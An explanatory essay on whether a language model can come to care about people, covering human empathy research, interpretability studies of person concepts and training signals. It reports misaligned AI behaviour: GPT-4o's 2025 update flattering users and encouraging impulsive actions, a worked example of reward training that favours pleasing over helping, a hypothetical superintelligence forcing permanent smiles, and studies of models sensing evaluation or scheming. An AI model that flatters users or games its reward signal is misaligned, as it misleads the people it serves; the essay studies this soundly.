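Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks inborn drives play a much smaller part. He argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people pick up from their culture in roughly the way a language model picks up concepts from text. A child hears adults talk about kindness and cruelty and learns what the words mean by predicting how people use them. Praise and blame then attach good and bad feelings to the concepts.

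Millidge says that inborn rewards are strong when someone is hungry or in danger, but that in a rich country most people's basic needs are met most of the time. Their inborn rewards then give them little guidance, so they decide what they *should* do by working out what would fit a concept such as "being a good person". On this account, Anna might write back to Tomas because she has learned that decent people do, and she might feel the pang only faintly or not at all.

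Millidge thinks this explains how people can come to care about almost anything. Feelings about one concept spread to others that people often mention with it, even when they have no logical connection, so supporters of one policy tend to pick up a set of unrelated opinions. He thinks most propaganda works this way. He also warns that his account goes well beyond the science and is almost certainly wrong in many details.

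Millidge and Byrnes disagree most sharply over where empathy comes from. Millidge has argued that it needs no special machinery, because any brain that learns to predict rewards will respond to another's pain somewhat as it does to its own. Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as feta and tofu. Our own stomachs don't hurt when someone else gets punched, so we have every opportunity to learn to tell another's pain from our own. If Millidge is right, learning from language and rewards might be enough for a system to be moved by Tomas's letter, but if Byrnes is right, a system without the inborn circuits could understand the letter perfectly and not be moved.

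### How strong is each route?

Some experimental evidence suggests that care can be trained. *How the Brain Learns to Care* (Wachtel) describes experiments in which psychologists at the University of Southern California showed people a cartoon character in good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether the participant had gained or lost. Those who had regularly gained when the character was happy later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, even though the rewards had stopped. When they chose gift cards for the character, they were also more likely to pick ones it would like, or to hesitate before refusing, when picking those cards lost them points. So a reward that had nothing to do with the character's welfare made people care about the character. However, the participants knew that it was a cartoon, and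 the experiments did not test whether the inborn detectors in Byrnes's model provide this kind of training in infancy.

A famous line of research seems to compare the pull of a particular person with the pull of an abstract idea. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for filling in an unrelated survey. They then gave each of them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of one little girl, and others gave statistics about starvation in Africa. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average donations were:

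| | One girl | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson roughly halved what people gave to the girl and barely changed what they gave to the statistical victims. In a second experiment, with 99 people, the researchers varied the lesson's wording to check that it hadn't simply implied that people give too much to individuals. They concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an identified victim without creating any for statistical victims.

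This result may depend on concepts as well as on cues such as the girl's face. Her letter also contained a story, and earlier experiments that Small and colleagues describe found a similar effect without a face. In one, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity said it had already selected the family than when it said it would do so later. Nobody learned who the family was in either case. No inborn detector could respond to the difference between "has been selected" and "will be selected", so if the effect is real, part of it must depend on how people think about the victim.

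The effect has held up badly. A meta-analysis of 41 studies, *The identifiable victim effect*, found an average correlation of only .05, so identifying a victim accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need. Maier and colleagues published a replication of the 2006 work in 2024. Identifying the victim had explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment, but it explained 0.0% in the replication, with a confidence interval that reached only 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. A close replication of a related experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, with 2,003 Americans, also found no difference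 between an identified and an unidentified single victim. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect failed in field experiments too.

Identified victims may still affect how people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports five experiments in which identified victims reliably produced stronger feelings but not larger donations. The 2006 study found the reverse, with larger donations to the girl but no significant difference in how upset or sympathetic people said they were. The newer results are consistent with both Byrnes's and Millidge's accounts, since a face can evoke feelings even when the decision about money depends on other things, such as what people think they ought to do.

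The two routes also don't seem to compete in people who give a great deal. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* studied effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, along with a group of exceptional altruists and ordinary controls. People with more empathic ability donated more to effective charities in both groups of altruists, and gave away a larger share of their income in the control group. These results are correlations, but they count against the idea that abstract concern takes over only where feeling is absent.

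We can't tell from the donation experiments how much of human care depends on cues. A donation of a few dollars is a poor measure of care, and none of these studies separates the effect of a face from the effect of the information that comes with it.

### Responses that survive knowing better

Some caring responses do persist even when the person knows better, as Seiffert's affection for her doll did. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the state behind such responses "alief". Someone on a glass walkway above a canyon believes that it is safe, but also has an alief with content more like "long way down, get off". Aliefs are automatic, and they come with feelings and urges that don't depend on the person's considered opinion.

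The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some responses ignore what a person knows because parts of the mind, such as early vision, are encapsulated, meaning that they work only on their own inputs and can't draw on the person's other knowledge. His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

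A response that persists after people know better may be learned rather than inborn, as research on the Müller-Lyer illusion suggests. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested people in 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari were not fooled at all. The researchers suggested that growing up among the square corners of buildings trains people to see the illusion.

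The same could be true of care. On Byrnes's model, a predictor that has learned to respond to babies might keep responding to a realistic doll even after the person knows it is a doll, because the predictor takes in how the doll looks to her as well as what she believes. The working test can therefore show that a response doesn't follow judgement, but not that it is inborn. An AI could also have such responses without any instincts. Learning from text could give it a habit of responding warmly to anything that writes like a suffering person, and the habit might persist even when the AI correctly judges that nobody is there.

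### What is left of the contrast

The disanalogy holds for one kind of human misfire, which depends on an innate mechanism that a language model lacks. A model that has learned only from text has no inborn detector for round cheeks, so it won't treasure a silicone doll for having them.

But if Byrnes's model is broadly correct, cues also help train human motives, and a language model is trained by signals too. After pretraining, developers adjust it using signals such as people's ratings of its answers, which are a crude guide to what those people want. So the useful comparison is between two learners whose concepts were richer than the signals that trained their motives. Anna's case is encouraging because she came to care about a stranger in another country, even though nothing in her inborn detectors represents such a person.

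Byrnes also gives an example of this teaching going wrong. He thinks the compassion/spite circuit produces the desire to be liked. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or comes over to talk, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. So a person may learn to want others to be happy with them more than they want others to be happy. Both desires count as responses to other people's pleasure, and the inborn signal doesn't distinguish between them. Byrnes thinks the strength of each desire depends partly on which situations set off the circuit most often as the person grows up.

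People also keep learning. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes stresses that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, so everyday contact with others keeps correcting what a person cares about. A model released with fixed weights gets no such correction. In this respect it is closer to the gosling after its critical period, and how its care turns out depends heavily on what it encountered in training.

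Millidge's account weakens the contrast further. On this account, human concern for strangers would already be attached to a concept learned from language, as proponents of the disanalogy hope an AI's care will be. Its failures would then be direct evidence of how such care fails, including the damage propaganda does by repeatedly mentioning a group of people alongside things that everyone already hates.

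## What language training puts into a model's concept of a person

The disanalogy holds only if a language model ends up with a rich concept of a person. In pretraining, the model is trained only to predict the next word of a text, so any concept of a person it forms is a by-product.

### Why predicting text requires tracking people

Suppose a model has to continue this passage:

> Leila hid her brother's birthday present in the oven, because he never cooked. The night before his birthday, he offered to make dinner for once. Leila jumped up and said she would much rather eat

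The most likely next word is "out", even though most people accept an offer of dinner and nobody in the passage has mentioned a restaurant. To see why, a reader has to infer that Leila wants the present to stay secret, that her brother doesn't know where it is, and that cooking would lead him to it. If she had hidden it in the wardrobe, "out" would be much less likely.

During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its error is

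loss = −ln(probability of the word that actually came next)

A model that gave "out" a probability of 2% would have a loss of 3.9 on this word, while one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.5. The training algorithm keeps adjusting the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the average loss. An adjustment that helps the network track who wants what reduces the loss on Leila's story and many others, so training tends to keep it.

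This kind of tracking helps a model predict much of what people write. Somebody who steps on a broken ankle will probably wince. A man whose wife died last month may lay the table for two, and whether he calls a visitor "Mum" or "Mrs Patel" depends on their relationship. It also helps the model to work out who is writing, because a nurse and a teenager would finish the same sentence differently.

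But a low loss doesn't prove that the model represents any of this, because training reinforces whatever improves prediction, including shortcuts. A model trained on hundreds of stories about nearly discovered presents might predict "out" without representing Leila's wishes.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models keep track of what characters believe. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without knowing what the other has done. They asked the models what each character believed, and intervened on the models' internal activity to see which parts the answers depended on. They found a recurring procedure they call a lookback. The model in effect labels the states that the characters bring about, then uses the label to retrieve the right one when asked. If one character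 could see the other, a further lookback retrieves what the other did and updates the observer's beliefs. This looks more like a general method for tracking beliefs than a memory of familiar plots. But the characters had only two objects to keep track of, and real people's beliefs are far more complicated.

### How researchers find a concept inside a network

As a language model processes a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which the network's layers update one after another. A direction is another list of the same length. To measure how strongly a word activates the direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

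score = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

If the score is high when the text is about fear and low when it isn't, the direction probably represents fear. A feature is a property the network represents, often by a direction like this.

One way to find a direction is to collect passages about frightened people and similar passages about calm people, average the activation vectors for each set, and subtract the calm average from the frightened one. If the vectors had only three entries and the averages were (2, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 1), the difference would be (0, 4, 0), so the second entry would carry the information about fear. In real models, that information is usually spread over many entries.

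Another way is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary it learns. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. After training, they work out what each direction represents, for example by reading the texts that activate it most.

Finding a direction shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by changing how active the direction is, then check whether the output changes as expected. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports this test on Gemma 3, a fairly small open model from Google. The researchers started with 426 nouns in four groups, such as social words and words for inner states. Another model wrote ten sentences ending in each noun. The researchers deleted the noun and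 recorded which features were active when Gemma was about to supply it. They then looked for features whose activity also matched human ratings of how strongly words relate to emotion, social life and so on.

Holding the best social feature at a high value made Gemma produce 14.7% more social associations for abstract words. The best feature for inner states increased associations with feelings and inner states by 9.4%. Some of the features also responded to unrelated words, so their labels are only approximate. Other features may have clear labels but little influence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model.

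Researchers have also found representations of feelings and of users in larger models. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The descriptions mentioned user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. They also showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated, which is a belief about what its testers were doing. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main cases with other methods.

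### What a rich concept would have to get right

Herring gulls represent eggs poorly, because their response adds up separate cues whether or not the cues belong together. A rich concept of a person would draw on many independent kinds of evidence, so a fake would have to match many of them at once. A reborn doll has a baby's face and weight, but no pulse or birth certificate. New information would also change the judgment, as the doll's mouth did for Lieutenant Short.

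The hardest requirement is to get odd cases right, where the usual signs of a person point in different directions.

| Case | Signs of a person | Signs against | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic doll | Face, size, weight | Silicone, no pulse | Nobody is there |
| Corpse | Human body, name, life story | No life | Somebody was there, and her wishes and family may still matter |
| Person in a coma | Living body, life story, family | No speech or response | A person |
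| Fictional character | Speech, wishes, pain, life story | Exists only in a story | Nobody to help |
| Simulated person | Possibly everything a person says and does | No living body | Disputed |

People disagree about the simulated person, so no verdict on it is plainly correct. A good concept would at least make the verdict depend on what they disagree about, such as whether the simulation feels anything.

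For a model trained on text, the fictional character is probably the hardest of the other four. A novel may describe Jane Eyre's beliefs, griefs and friendships in far more detail than a newspaper gives about any real earthquake victim. Predicting her next sentence also takes much the same skills as predicting a real woman's. So training encourages a model to represent her unhappiness more than the fact that she doesn't exist. The model can still learn the difference, because people mention authors and chapters when they write about characters. But a few paragraphs of a story, without context, can look exactly like a memoir. A model trained only on images would have more trouble with the doll.

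### How model concepts compare with human ones

Most comparisons between human and model concepts use ordinary words and objects, so they are only indirect evidence about the unusual cases. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports a particularly large comparison. The researchers repeatedly named or showed three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Most people given a dog, a cow and a hammer would pick the hammer, which suggests that they see the dog and the cow as similar.

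The 1,854 objects could form over a billion such triplets. The researchers collected about 4.7 million judgements from ChatGPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the objects, and as many from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received pictures. They compared these with 4.7 million judgements by people. From each set they derived 66 dimensions, such as how closely an object relates to food, that could predict the choices.

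The dimensions predicted how similar each group found pairs of objects, with a correlation of 0.71 for ChatGPT, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are easy to misread. They show how well 66 dimensions summarize each group's own judgements, not how closely the models agree with people. Other results from the study are more relevant to that:

- **Categories.** The researchers used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories. They got 83.4% right with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with the human ones. Guessing would get about 10%.
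- **Similarity.** For two open models, the researchers compared similarity judgements directly with people's. The correlation was 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which handles only text, and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which also handles images.
- **Content.** People and models shared dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red, black or tubular things, while the models had some narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear.

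Predicting text can therefore produce much of the human way of grouping objects, but less of the part that depends on appearance. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also supports this. It used a text-trained model's representations to predict human judgements and found that the model differed from people on dimensions that depend on vision. The model also placed human body parts closer to man-made objects than it placed other animals.

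These results are weak evidence about a model's concept of a person. A model could group objects perfectly and still have a poor idea of what grief is. People can recognize a hammer by sight, but the things that matter most about a person, such as what she believes and whether she is in pain, are mostly invisible.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, came closer to this by including emotion. They compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Some scales were about feelings or mental images, such as how exciting a word is. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or about movement, such as how much they use their torso. For each scale and model, the researchers asked whether the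 model's ratings were less like a typical person's than another person's would be. They found no evidence of a shortfall in these shares of the comparisons:

| Kind of scale | Comparisons with no evidence of a shortfall |
|---|---|
| Not tied to senses or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 did best, with no evidence of a shortfall on any of the seven scales in the first group. Models also trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision.

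A lack of direct experience may matter less than these numbers suggest. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with limited vision had concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that people can learn a new concept from language alone. When looking after someone with a burn, knowing that burns are very painful and that cool water helps is probably more important than knowing what a burn feels like. Both facts are in first aid books. However, a carer who has never been burned has still felt pain, whereas a language model has only descriptions of it, so its concept of pain may have gaps that are hard to find with rating scales.

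Chlapanis and colleagues found a gap that is harder to dismiss, because it concerns feelings and appears in much newer models. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. People had done the same task in an earlier study. For a word like "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. Compared with people, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states. The models mentioned the senses, movement and social life about as often as people did, but not necessarily for the same words, so the researchers also compared the answers word by word. The best model correlated with people at only about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the figures were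 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The same models did well when asked directly. They rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and social life. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better on this task. So the models can report a good deal about how words relate to feelings, but they don't bring it up unasked as people do.

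If this carried over to dealing with people, a model could answer every question about how frightened a patient is and still draw up her treatment plan without considering her fear. People make a similar mistake when they fail to help someone because they aren't thinking about her. But we should be careful about concluding this from lists of associations with single words. Companies also train chat models to give informative answers, which may encourage them to list related terms and definitions. Chlapanis and colleagues instead blame training on text prediction, and they doubt that more of it will close the gap.

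Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) found a related inconsistency in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They estimated how people and models organize 30 items, using different tasks such as listing features and judging which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The estimates agreed across tasks for people but not for models. Models have improved greatly since then, but a concept that gives different results depending on how someone asks is still a worse foundation for care than its best score suggests, because an AI that looks after people will mostly have to notice their needs without being asked.

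A talk posted in January 2026, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, starts from the tests that scientists have developed for infants, animals and people with brain injuries, who can't simply explain what they understand. The speaker argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If that is right, we can infer less from a model's good scores than from a child's. Parents who hear a child use "dog" correctly fifty times can be fairly confident that the child will get the next dog right, since children tend to make familiar mistakes, such as calling a wolf a dog. Nobody has as much experience of how models go wrong, so a model that is right about fifty ordinary people could still be wrong about a person in a coma.

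### Researchers report what they can read

Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work inside, often finds representations that people can understand. Carlsmith counts this as evidence for human-like concepts, but he adds that the evidence has "serious selection effects". Researchers look for a direction in the network that represents fear because they have a word for fear. If the network also relies on a property that no human language has a word for, they may never look for it, and may not be able to describe it if they find it.

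The tools can add to the bias. A lens is a method for reading out a model's concepts partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that works better mainly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. This makes sense for following a model's reasoning, but anyone who used the results to judge how human-like the model is would be looking at its most readable part.

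Some interpretability results that seem meaningful may not reflect anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the scientists deliberately did not correct for running many tests at once. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose connections are still random. A claim to have found a model's concept of suffering is much stronger if the same method finds nothing similar in an untrained network.

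Features can also leave out much of what a model does. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model about as good at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The methods have changed since, but his estimate shows how much can be missing from an impressive-looking list of features.

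Even a perfect list of a model's features would not show how they work together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that a network has to fit many features into limited space, which can create strong connections between features that are never active together. So a strong connection between a model's features for "child in pain" and "help" might look like compassion in its weights but have no effect on what the model does.

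Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain such mechanisms completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and towards new research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitoring their internal activity has become more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse engineering in a similar way (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Researchers can identify parts of a model's concept of a person, but nobody can yet lay out the whole concept and check it for errors.

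Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic. The field turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of this to fixable problems with the design of early networks and with the tools for studying them. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of connections. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are rarely active in ways that matter, and that short descriptions can predict when they will respond.

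If this holds up, it would reduce the selection effect, because researchers could examine a network neuron by neuron instead of searching for concepts they already have in mind. They might then find what a model uses to tell a person from a character in a novel, including any part nobody would have thought to look for. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum reply to the Goodfire work, praises it but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret.

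## How a concept of a person could become something a model cares about

A model could have an excellent concept of a person and use it only to predict text. To care about people, it must also act differently depending on whether it thinks someone will benefit or suffer, and something in its training has to link the concept to its actions in this way. Researchers were arguing about how to create that link long before chatbots existed, and one early proposal closely resembles Hinton's idea of giving AI a maternal instinct.

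### Smiles as a training signal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving future machines an innate, unconditional love for all humans. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took a mother's love for her children as his model. He had no faith in fixed laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are always ambiguous and a superintelligent lawyer would look for loopholes. His plan had two stages:

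1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more complex machines, as emotions that reinforce behaviour positively when people are happy and negatively when they are unhappy.

He warned against reducing these emotions to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine might then learn to let unhappy people die.

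In a mailing-list exchange two years later, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the same criterion. In a later version, the machine fills the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, explained that training wouldn't prevent this because a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh any number of human frowns.

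In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard argued that simple values grow richer as a mind learns. A baby first loves its mother for her touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and later connects these to everything it knows about her. Hibbard himself was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but he never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. His argument is close to Byrnes's later view that crude signals can train a response to something much richer.

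His other answer, in 2006, was that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions better than people do, so they would not mistake tiny smiley faces for human smiles.

### Would the machine not know, or not care?

People still disagree about what the smiley faces were supposed to show. On one reading, the machine fails to learn the category. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine trained on examples of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car. These examples don't determine whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile.

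For example, a black-and-white picture of only four pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, the other six could each be a smile or a non-smile, so 2⁶, or 64, categories fit every label. How a machine generalizes determines which of them it learns. For pictures of a realistic size, the number of remaining categories is far too large to write out.

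Yudkowsky also retells a story, which may not be true, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but later did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather, a cue that matched the concept in every photograph they had.

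On the other reading, the machine knows what people mean by happiness and pursues something else. Alignment researchers have a slogan for this, "the genie knows but doesn't care". In the same essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds in teaching a machine exactly which human expressions are smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it wires somebody's face into a permanent smile and makes copies. It has recognized the smile correctly, and it may know that this isn't what Hibbard wanted.

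Language models are much better news on the first reading than on the second. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three problems that people often run together:

- **Understanding.** The AI knows what people value.
- **Specifying.** Its makers have a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, in a form they can inspect and use.
- **Caring.** The AI pursues outcomes that score well on that function.

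Barnett, writing in 2023, agrees that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute never thought a powerful AI would fail to understand human values. But he argues that they expected those values to be hard to specify, and that GPT-4 made specifying them look much easier. When asked whether an outcome is good, GPT-4 usually answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Barnett thinks the researchers should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they used to, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone.

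Yudkowsky's essay supports both readings. It describes the real problem as one of communication, which suggests that the machine doesn't know what people want, but the permanent smile suggests that it doesn't care. The two readings fit together because Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected programmers to have to set an AI's goals while it was still too simple to understand people. Anything it understood later would come too late to change what it wanted. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett reports that Rob Bensinger, one of those colleagues, has since said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. Developers can now train a model's behaviour after it has learned what people mean.

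### Why early concepts might shape motives

Carlsmith argues from this order of events that concepts learned in pretraining are more likely to shape a model's motives, though he accepts that a model can know what "harmlessness" means without being motivated by it.

Training could plausibly make a model care about people through many small changes to its network, each in a direction that reduces its error. Suppose developers reward a model for warning people about dangerous drug combinations. If the model already has a concept of harm to a person, strengthening a few connections from that concept to its warnings will improve its answers on thousands of combinations at once. Without the concept, training would have to build many separate rules.

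Natural selection had no such shortcut, because no ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness. Modern humans have the concept, but it has changed little about what they want. A technical agenda from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, which Barnett quotes, points out that people who learn why selection made sex pleasurable don't start to find contraceptives abhorrent. The agenda uses this example to show that understanding a goal doesn't make anyone pursue it. But the example also fits Carlsmith's argument, because these people learned the concept after their motives had formed.

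Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training methods have produced decent behaviour in existing models, and that this behaviour carries over reasonably well to new situations. When models do misbehave, they mostly pursue goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task. He complains that pessimists learn from disasters like Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but not from how rare such disasters have been. He still finds it plausible that models' motives would look very strange if we fully understood them. Some of the reasoning that models wrote out in Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of scheming gave him a "fairly creepy" feeling.

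The main weakness of the argument is that pretraining also supplies every other human concept. A model that has learned the concept of kindness has also learned the concepts of flattery, good manners and seeming kind. If learning a concept early makes it more likely to shape motives, this applies to all of them, and the outcome depends on which ones later training strengthens.

### Three ways to tie behaviour to a concept

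The simplest method is imitation. In pretraining, a model learns to continue the words of many kinds of people, from nurses to murderers, so it can produce many characters but has no reason to favour one. Developers then train it on example conversations in which an assistant responds patiently and considerately. The model is still predicting the next word, but it now produces the considerate assistant by default. This training reinforces whatever helps the model predict the assistant's replies, which could be the assistant's concern for the user or a set of phrases that concerned people tend to use.

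Developers can also train a model on documents that describe good values, such as essays or reports about how a well-behaved AI acts. These documents don't show the model how to reply to anyone, so they affect its behaviour only if it connects the AI they describe with the character it plays.

The third method is reinforcement. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. In the usual formula,

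probability that people prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the main model so that its answers get higher scores. In a variant called constitutional AI, a second model makes the comparisons using a written list of principles.

Millidge, who thinks that human values are mostly concepts learned from language, divides the whole task into three problems:

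1. The AI must form concepts of human values that are close to the real ones. He expects this to be the easiest part, and to get easier as models improve.
2. Training must make the AI pursue what those concepts describe. He thinks that methods based on ratings do this to some extent, but nobody knows how far.
3. The result must withstand optimization, both by outsiders who try to manipulate the AI and by parts of the AI that search for whatever its own values score highly.

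Millidge was most uncertain about the second, because a reward doesn't specify what was good about the answer. A model that gets a high score for comforting a grieving user could have earned it by being kind, by agreeing with her, or by writing three tidy paragraphs. He hoped that this problem would become easier in larger models, because their concepts are clearer and developers can explain in words why an answer was good.

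Millidge also gave an early example of training that generalized through a concept nobody had intended. ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that any rater had judged songs about either man, and thought it more likely that the model had associated approval with one political side in general.

### A rating is itself a cue

The strongest objection to the disanalogy between human and AI care is that the signal that trains a model's motives is crude, even if its concepts are rich. A thumbs-up is a simple perceptible feature that usually accompanies a benefit to the user, just as roundness usually accompanies an egg. If motives attach to whatever best predicts the thumbs-up, the model may care about approval even if it has a good concept of a person.

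A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model scores possible replies by

score = w₁ × helps + w₂ × pleases

and that both weights start at zero. In every training example, the good reply both helps the user and pleases her. Pleasing is easier to detect, so it registers as 2 and helping as 1. Each step of training increases a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁. Training stops when good replies score 1, which happens at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4.

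Later, a user needs to hear that she should have a lump on her neck examined. An honest reply would help but not please her, so it scores 0.2, while a soothing reply that pleases her without helping scores 0.8. The model could detect helpfulness all along, but its behaviour came to depend mostly on whether a reply pleases the user.

More training can fix this if it includes replies that have only one of the two features. Suppose raters also give a score of 1 to replies that help without pleasing, and 0 to replies that please without helping. Then only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fit all the examples. So a crude signal doesn't necessarily make the model care about the wrong thing, but somebody has to recognize unwelcome help and reward it.

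Something like the first outcome happened to OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people excessively. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

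OpenAI's checks had a similar weakness. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. When training has rewarded a model for winning approval, a trial that also measures approval is unlikely to reveal that the model seeks it at users' expense.

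GPT-4o could explain what flattery is and why it can hurt people, so its flattery was not a failure of understanding. It resembles Byrnes's account of how people can come to want others to be pleased with them more than they want others to be happy. The flattery was easy to notice because it was so heavy, and users were soon mocking it in public. A model that told people what they wanted to hear only when they couldn't check whether it was true would be much harder to catch.

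Replacing users' ratings with written principles helps with flattery, but it doesn't remove the objection. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), which is about AI in healthcare, describes constitutional AI as a chain of stand-ins. The judging model stands in for the values people care about, and the reward model imitates the judge. Even an excellent clinical constitution affects what a model tells a patient only through this chain. Each model in the chain can also score some outputs far too highly, which is the same kind of problem as the extreme inputs of trained networks.

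### Training on one bad habit

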